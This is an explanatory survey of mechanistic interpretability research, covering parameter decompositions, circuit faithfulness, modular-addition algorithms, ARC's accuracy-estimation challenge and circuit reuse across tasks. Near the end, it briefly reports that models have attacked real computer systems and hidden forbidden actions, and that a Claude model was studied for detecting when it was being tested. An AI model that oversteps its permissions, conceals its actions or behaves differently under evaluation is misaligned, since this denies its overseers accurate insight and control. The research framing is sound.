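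The graph has 150 subcomponents. On one of its two strongest paths, the first MLP block encodes from "princess" that the person is female, and attention in the last layer moves this information to "lost". Removing the last subcomponent on this path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost", which the model classifies as a verb, and raises the probability of a pronoun. Not every subcomponent has a single role, since one on the first path also matters in scientific text.

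When the researchers searched without random or adversarial masks, they found a graph with only six subcomponents, which nearly match the strongest ones on these two paths. Running the model with just these six gives "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But the adversary can reduce that to below 0.0005 by changing the strengths of the other subcomponents. With the 150-part graph, the adversary only reduces the probability to 0.443.

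The six subcomponents are therefore enough to produce the answer, but they leave out parts that the full model needs to suppress other answers. Drori's pruned circuits in weight-sparse models also performed well while misrepresenting the full model. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this problem affects much of the published work on circuits, because few of its tests include an adversary.

A second example shows how misleading the easier test can be. The model closes the bracket in "<u,v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the graph's second-layer attention outputs from the full model reduces this to 0.015. Removing them from the graph, with all other subcomponents switched off, leaves the probability near 1.

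The graphs for similar prompts overlap. The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents and shares 95 of them, at the same token positions, with the 150-subcomponent princess graph. A six-subcomponent version of the prince graph uses subcomponents that are less specific to one gender. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with those six, the model predicted "his", so it may treat male pronouns as the default.

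### Editing a subcomponent

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third MLP block that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced the write vector U with

U′ = −α u_o / ‖u_o‖

where u_o is the direction that raises the logit of the token "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because V · x is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon. The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

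They compared the manual edit with *LoRA*, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges that fine-tuning still performs better. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents for them alone. The edit supports their interpretation of what activates the subcomponent, but it doesn't test what the original write vector did, because they replaced it.

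A later experiment at Goodfire on the same model changed even less. It rescaled one subcomponent, labelled as German, in the last attention layer. This made the model no better than chance at predicting German, with little damage to its English. Training the scaling factor, a single number, took about four German tokens, compared with 32 for LoRA. The model's French and Spanish were almost unaffected, although nothing in the training protected them, while LoRA often damaged both. Its Italian got worse because the subcomponent also responds to some Italian text, which the label didn't reflect. The four tokens exclude the large amount of German text already used to find and label the subcomponent, so the comparison with LoRA favours the subcomponent.

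### Comparison with transcoders and sparse factors

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on the model and replaced all four MLP blocks at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, and this held for all three ways they counted the parts.

However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each block's output separately. VPD's advantage disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders on the final output. The best transcoders with 16 active features per block raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

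Those transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained on the original residual stream, and others on a stream that earlier transcoders had altered. When transcoders trained on the original stream were given the altered one, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors as well as to imitate the MLP blocks.

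VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. It always used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, even as the number available ranged from half to four times the usual, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as the features of normally trained transcoders in a test where a language model had to spot the text that did not belong among a subcomponent's or feature's examples.

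The number of subcomponents is stable, but the subcomponents themselves vary with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with other seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write vectors, 0.52 for read vectors and 0.28 for whole subcomponents, compared with 0.81 for features from normally trained per-layer transcoders. They suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a particular subcomponent belongs to one convenient way of dividing the computation, and finding it in one run is weak evidence that the model contains it as a distinct mechanism.

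*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more efficient way to divide a weight matrix W. The method approximates W as AB, where most entries of both A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. In tests that replaced a single matrix, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders and a variant of VPD while using less than 1% as much training data. The original form of VPD was not accurate enough for a fair comparison of circuits.

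The new method's circuits for tasks such as greater-than and name completion needed fewer connections at equal accuracy, in models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B. But a VPD subcomponent can read and write every coordinate, so counting connections favours a method that makes them sparse by design. Yan and colleagues also tested their circuits by setting the other units to their averages or to zero. Neither test would reveal parts that cancel each other, so the small circuits may omit some of what the model uses.

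### What has been decomposed and what has been explained

VPD decomposed all of the model's attention and MLP matrices, but researchers have explained only a few of the model's computations. They have described three attention patterns in one layer and the main paths for a few short prompts. Even for those prompts, they did not try to explain all of the roughly 150 subcomponents in each graph.

Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graphs alone, because an edge gives the strength of an effect on one prompt but not the rule that produces it. Gradients can also understate the effect of an attention head that already attends almost entirely to one token.

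Several subcomponents in an MLP block can feed the same neuron, and the neuron's response to them together differs from the sum of its responses to each alone. A rough measure suggests that most pairs interact little, but the second layer's MLP block has many strong interactions. That layer also has only 848 live subcomponents, compared with more than 3,400 in the first and last layers, and the researchers suspect that its decomposition went partly wrong.

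Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short labels for the 10,000 subcomponents that matter most often, using up to 30 excerpts for each. The labels mostly describe the text on which a subcomponent matters, not how it combines with others. Rarer subcomponents have no label, so a computation that the model needs only on unusual inputs could go unnoticed. The remainder Δ has no description either, and without it the model performs as if it had been pretrained with 18% less compute.

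VPD did not decompose the embedding matrix, which holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. This matrix gives each token its starting vector and, at the end, converts the residual stream into logits. The six-part princess graph also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". The first subcomponent on its gender path reads directly from the embedding, so the starting vectors of "princess" and "lady" must already share something that the subcomponent detects. The decomposition shows how the model uses this similarity, but not how the embedding represents it.

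## Tiny networks trained on one task: modular addition and the second-largest number

Nobody has fully explained a language model, even a small one with 67 million parameters. A full explanation is more realistic for a network trained on a single arithmetic task, because the right answers follow a known rule and researchers can often test every possible input.

The best-known such task is *modular addition*, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 50 + 70 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do this, then worked out its algorithm from the weights.

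### Adding numbers as angles

The transformer has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads "a b =" and predicts the sum at the equals sign. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

The trained network represents each number as a point on each of several circles. On circle k, the number a lies at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the network stores the point as cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). It relies on five circles, and Nanda and colleagues call their k values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) the network's *key frequencies*.

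On circle 14, adding 1 to a number rotates its point by 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6 degrees. Leaving out whole turns, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 70 is at 242.1 degrees. These angles add up to 312.2 degrees, which is the angle of 7.

The network has sines and cosines to work with rather than angles, so it combines them using the standard identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

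sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each term multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the values it moves by its attention weights, and in two of the four heads both of these vary as waves of the same frequency. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings. The MLP neurons complete the calculation, and the network then scores each possible answer c with

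logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over the key frequencies and α_k is the weight of each. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer. The table shows their values for 50 + 70, with every α_k set to 1 for simplicity.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
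| 112 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On circle 14, 7 and 112 fall at almost the same point, because they are eight steps apart and eight steps make almost a full turn. On circle 35, they are nearly opposite each other. The network needs several frequencies so that it can use one to rule out answers that are hard to tell apart on another.

### How well the formula fits the network

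The final weights match this account closely. A single matrix describes how the 512 neurons affect the 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. They also measured the neurons' activations along these directions. For the cosine at k = 14, they found

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

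which is almost exactly 44.1 times the identity for cos(w(a+b)). A single term of this kind explained 93–98% of the variance along each of the ten directions.

In ablation experiments, removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from assigning equal probability to all 113 numbers.

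The account is still approximate. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits. The rest seems to be mostly noise, since the network performs better without it, but the account would have to include that noise to predict the network's exact loss. Also, 79 of the 512 neurons do not fit the single-frequency description well.

The team also tracked the key frequencies during training. The network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400, and the circuit formed between then and epoch 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers.

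### Clocks and pizzas

Four more networks with different random seeds used the same algorithm but different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found with addition modulo 59 that a larger change to the architecture can change the algorithm.

They call the algorithm described above the *clock*. It depends on attention to multiply, so they trained a second kind of transformer in which every attention weight is fixed at the same value. It still puts the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between the two points:

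midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint's direction depends on half the sum. The network can double this angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values. The result is

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the *pizza* algorithm because it divides the inside of the circle into slices. The extra factor makes the algorithm weak when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles.

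This weakness also helps test whether a network uses the pizza or the clock method. When the researchers kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. In the ordinary transformer, accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference.

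Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks tended to learn the clock when attention was strong and the pizza when it was weak, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks may use the clock on one circle and the pizza on another.

Many networks that solved the task perfectly did not use clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the team's strict criterion for circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later work. These figures come from a deliberately wide range of settings, so they do not measure how common such solutions are in ordinary transformers.

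### Other groups and rival explanations

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks based on *groups*, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called S₅. Combining two of these rearrangements, a and b, means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on seven groups. They proposed that the networks turn each operation g into a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a *representation*. The network then computes

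logit(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. A rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the clock's formula is a special case.

Each group has a fixed list of basic representations, and networks that differed only in their random seed learned different ones. Across 50 seeds for S₅, most networks used two representations, some used more, and none used the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks share a general algorithm, and against *strong universality*, in which they share the same features and circuits. The list would still catalogue the possible features for this family of tasks.

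However, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network on S₅ and S₆ and described a different algorithm. In this account, the network sorts rearrangements into *cosets*, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to third place, and uses these to narrow down the answer. Both teams tested their accounts with experiments on the network. Ablation can show that a network needs the information in certain directions, but not how the neurons combine it.

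Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. In the most common representation of S₅, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, p and q, and together the neurons compute

logit(z) = −Σ pᵀ ρ(x⁻¹ z y⁻¹) q × ReLU(dᵀ(p − q))

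where x and y are the inputs, z is a possible answer and d is a fixed direction. At the right answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity, and pᵀq is largest when p and q are the same vector. The ReLU is always zero for those pairs, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with *compact proofs*, a method from earlier work on a network that finds the largest of four numbers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input.

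The program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It calculates how much higher the right answer scores than any other answer in that version, then calculates the most that the real network could deviate from it. If the lead is larger than the possible deviation, the real network must be right on that input. Because the program always checks against the real weights, a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false.

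For 45% of the networks trained on S₅, a proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and computing this guarantee was three times faster than brute force. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too loose. Wu and colleagues also cite a result for modular addition that interprets the ReLU neurons as performing numerical integration and bounds the network's error in linear time. These guarantees are much stronger evidence of understanding than a good fit, though the S₅ networks have only 14,400 possible inputs, few enough to test them all.

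### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, the pizza and cosets are versions of one algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

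The number 113 is prime, so it does not split into smaller divisions like this. McCracken and colleagues show that neurons do something similar with *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that produce nearly the same response in a neuron. For example, a neuron with frequency 14 responds similarly to 7, 15 and 23, because each step of eight is almost a full turn. Neurons with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the answer is the number that fits all the groups.

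Their theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. With m random frequencies, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives m > 3.9, so four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a 10% lead. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of n across MLPs, clocks and pizzas. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings are an exception and use all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies.

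This unified view settles much of the dispute about universality by describing the networks more abstractly. The networks still differ in behaviour, because the pizza algorithm handles opposite numbers poorly, unlike the clock algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports the unified view with evidence that networks trained on modular addition tend to arrange their logits in a common shape, but it covers no other task.

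*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and found that the network converts multiplication to addition by representing each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In coordinates based on these exponents, the embedding again contains only a few frequencies. Multiplication had seemed to require a different and messier algorithm because, in the original coordinates, every frequency was present. A network can therefore look uninterpretable when it is analysed using the wrong mathematical description.

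### A stricter standard: estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC published AlgZoo in January 2026 because its researchers thought the field had spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models. They define an explanation of a network as a *mechanistic estimate* of its performance, deduced from the network's structure rather than measured by running it on random inputs and counting its mistakes. If a network chooses among ten answers, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, but a very poor one.

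One of the two ways ARC judges estimates is by comparing their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 random inputs typically give an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, and a good mechanistic estimate should be at least as close. Since one estimate could be right by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, such as copies with noise added to the weights.

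The other measure is *surprise accounting*, which counts how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A fact with a 1 in 2 chance of being true adds 1 bit, and a fact with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. The total includes every surprising fact that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise left in the network's accuracy. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network during training.

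### Ten parameters, explained in full

The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are *recurrent*, so they read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. The smallest network has 10 parameters and reads a sequence of two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

ARC's hand-built version of this network shows the method. Its two hidden neurons, u and v, start at zero, and each new number s updates them as follows:

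u ← ReLU(−u + v + s)

v ← ReLU(u − v − s)

If the sequence is 2, 5, the two neurons have values (2, 0) after the first number and (3, 0) after the second. For any sequence x, y, their final values are u = ReLU(y − x) and v = ReLU(x − y). The logit for the first position is u − v and the logit for the second is v − u. For 2, 5, the logits are 3 and −3, so the network correctly outputs the first position.

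The trained network has weights with the same signs but slightly different sizes. The second logit minus the first is always a₀x − a₁y, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and their values depend on which of six regions of the plane contains (x, y). In four regions, only one neuron is active and the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x = y, where the right answer changes, and in these regions a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048).

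The network therefore changes its answer along a line very slightly tilted from x = y, and it makes mistakes in the two thin wedges between the lines. Together the wedges span about 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution, which is the same in every direction, so the error rate is that angle divided by a full circle:

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. ARC needed only a few calculations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

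ARC's surprise accounting for the same explanation comes to about 40 bits:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ nearly match in the other two regions | 22 |

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, so it regards the network as fully understood. The estimate of the network's accuracy is solid, but the claim about surprise is less solid because ARC judged the amount of optimisation rather than measuring it.

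Checking every region would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 32-parameter network, which has four hidden neurons and takes three numbers as input, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid some of the checks. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands this network, which is 98.5% accurate. It used what it learned to build a network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

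### Where the 432-parameter network defeats the method

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Approximately, each new number s updates them by

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(s − n₂ − n₄)

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
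| 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, so their sum is the current maximum (or zero, if every number so far is negative). Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this. Neuron 7 computes the maximum minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. These *leave-one-out maxima* help find the second-largest number because it becomes the maximum when the largest is left out.

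ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC did not work out how the errors affect the answer.

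As a result, ARC has no adequate mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy. Using the hand-built network's 99% as the estimate would give an error of 3.7 percentage points, about the typical error from sampling only 33 sequences. ARC has set a public challenge to produce a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling, which it would consider a major research breakthrough.

Readers who took up the challenge have described more of the network. One fitted the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that setting every input except the two largest to zero makes the network 100% accurate. The same reader found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, which the network uses to determine the position, and that a smaller shift indicates which of the two largest numbers came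 first. Almost every ablation did serious damage, so the network seems to have few spare neurons.

Much of this describes what the neurons do when the network runs. A mechanistic estimate would require deducing the same patterns from the weights and calculating how often they lead to a wrong answer. None of these replies gave such an estimate, and the challenge appears to still be open.

### Is this a fair standard?

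The standard is a fair test of whether someone fully understands a network. The hand-built network uses a sensible method for the task, but it doesn't explain why the trained one fails on nearly 5% of sequences. An estimate of accuracy has to account for those failures, while an explanation can be plausible without covering them. Language models also do this task easily, so ARC considers full understanding of its networks practically a prerequisite for full understanding of a language model.

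The standard is too strict as a test of useful understanding. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network adds numbers and predicted the effects of ablations without calculating the network's error rate from its weights. The standard also does not require an explanation that a person can follow, since a long automatic calculation could pass. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". It wants algorithms that estimate quantities such as the probability of an output so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never produce it.

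### The laboratories change course

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from full reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted over the previous year to *pragmatic interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with experiments. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

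One example behind this change came from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could detect that it was being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that adding a direction to the activations had worked better there than more complex methods. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

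Critics think this approach could discourage the research that leads to real understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another critic, in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to judging interpretability against methods that never look inside the model. The critic argues that only work that beats those methods on a metric will survive, whether or not it explains anything. The Google DeepMind team allows for curiosity-driven research, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and checking the results on a practical task.

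Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. The team's main goal had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less about what they are doing. These are good reasons to put other work first, but they don't show that a full account is impossible. Cammarata thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better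 than the field had feared.

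## Do circuits hold across inputs, tasks, models and methods?

If the circuit behind one task uses the same parts from prompt to prompt, and those parts do little for other tasks, someone could monitor or edit the model's behaviour on that task alone without having to explain the whole network. Most circuits described so far were each found with one set of prompts, one model and one search method, which is too little to show whether they meet these conditions. Several newer studies trace many circuits at once and compare them.

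### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The five models have 2 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each circuit contains the highest-scoring 10% of parts, which are attention heads and whole MLP blocks in one version of the experiment and single MLP neurons in the other.

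To measure consistency, they put every part that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits into a task circuit S. With C_i for the circuit of prompt i,

reuse = average over i of (number of parts in both S and C_i) / (number of parts in C_i)

In a made-up example with three addition prompts, S consists of A, B and C, and the average reuse is 67%.

| Prompt | Parts in its circuit | Of these, in S | Reuse |
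|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = | A, B, C, D | A, B, C | 75% |
| 5 + 2 = | A, B, C, E | A, B, C | 75% |
| 6 + 1 = | A, B, F, G | A, B | 50% |

Specificity compares the damage from ablating different circuits:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points. If ablating two other tasks' circuits lowers it by 5 and 15 points, an average of 10, the gap is 50. If ablating them lowers it by 58 and 62 points, the gap is 0, and the addition circuit matters no more for addition than the other two do on average.

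Li and Subramani scored the parts with the averaged-gradient method of Hanna and colleagues (EAP-IG) and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps total attribution constant from layer to layer.

| Parts | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
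| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent from prompt to prompt but not specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but barely recur across prompts. Using SAE features instead of neurons helped little in Gemma 2 2B, where the feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

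Much of the overlap between tasks comes from the MLP blocks. A prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 23 parts, and more than 90% of the parts in the task circuits found with EAP-IG are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two tasks' circuits would almost certainly share most of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head attends mainly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to the relevant tokens whatever the task.

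The low specificity is therefore a stronger argument against using whole MLP blocks as parts of a circuit than against circuits made of heads at particular token positions, such as the one for name completion in GPT-2 small. It also shows that an overlap count establishes little on its own. Without further interventions, the 78% of heads that Merullo and colleagues found in common between two tasks could have been heads that every task needs.

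Low reuse of neurons is not always a flaw, since two science questions about different subjects presumably need different facts, and so different neurons. Reuse was higher for the colour questions and Boolean expressions, which follow a more uniform pattern. Ablating the few recurring neurons still lowered accuracy on most tasks, but ablating the neuron circuit for name completion left accuracy unchanged.

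How much circuits overlap can also depend on how their tasks are logically related. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten ways of editing a string and found a circuit for each. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy it once, with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit never repeated a string correctly. The circuit for reversing a string could not copy at all. These circuits are made of individual activations, and the model learned only string edits, so its tasks were less likely to share general-purpose parts than a language model's tasks are.

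### Different circuits for the same computation

If a researcher traces a task on two sets of prompts and gets two different circuits, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the search may have found two descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) tested these explanations with a copying task in which the model reads A B C D … A B C and should predict D. They grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control set that mixes the bands. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

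The search method, ACDC, goes through the model's edges and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. The result can be somewhat arbitrary when two routes carry the same information. Removing either one alone does little harm, so ACDC removes one and then has to keep the other. A small difference in the prompts can determine which route it keeps.

The circuits differed by band. The overlap between two circuits (the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them) was 0.013 to 0.032 higher within a band than between bands. But repeated searches on the same band also gave quite different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches.

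To find out whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. They then computed

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other bands / gain in accuracy on the same band

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others, an efficiency of 0.97. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 0.81. Edges that look specific to rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked almost perfectly in the four larger models.

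A negative result like this is convincing only if the same tests can detect a real difference. The team therefore trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt or looking up a memorised answer, with the prompt's first token determining which to follow. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that the rules depend on different parts. The edges for one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency was −0.06).

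Whole circuits were less interchangeable than the added edges. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains the difference. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, transfer efficiency was again high (0.94 to 0.99), but the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger or better.

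### One circuit for several mechanisms

The opposite error is also possible. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, and searched for a single circuit. In entity binding, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The table gives the circuits' faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

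| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is as faithful as the separate circuits for addition and entity binding. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a model uses one mechanism for all the prompts in a data set.

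The same thing could happen unnoticed within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of items, the sentence structure or the subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

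The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. Median overlap was 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap did not distinguish these cases well.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each, then searching for one circuit per group. The grouping largely separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. For the other pairs, the circuits found for these groups were not consistently more distinct than those found for random groups, so the method can suggest where mechanisms differ but cannot yet establish it.

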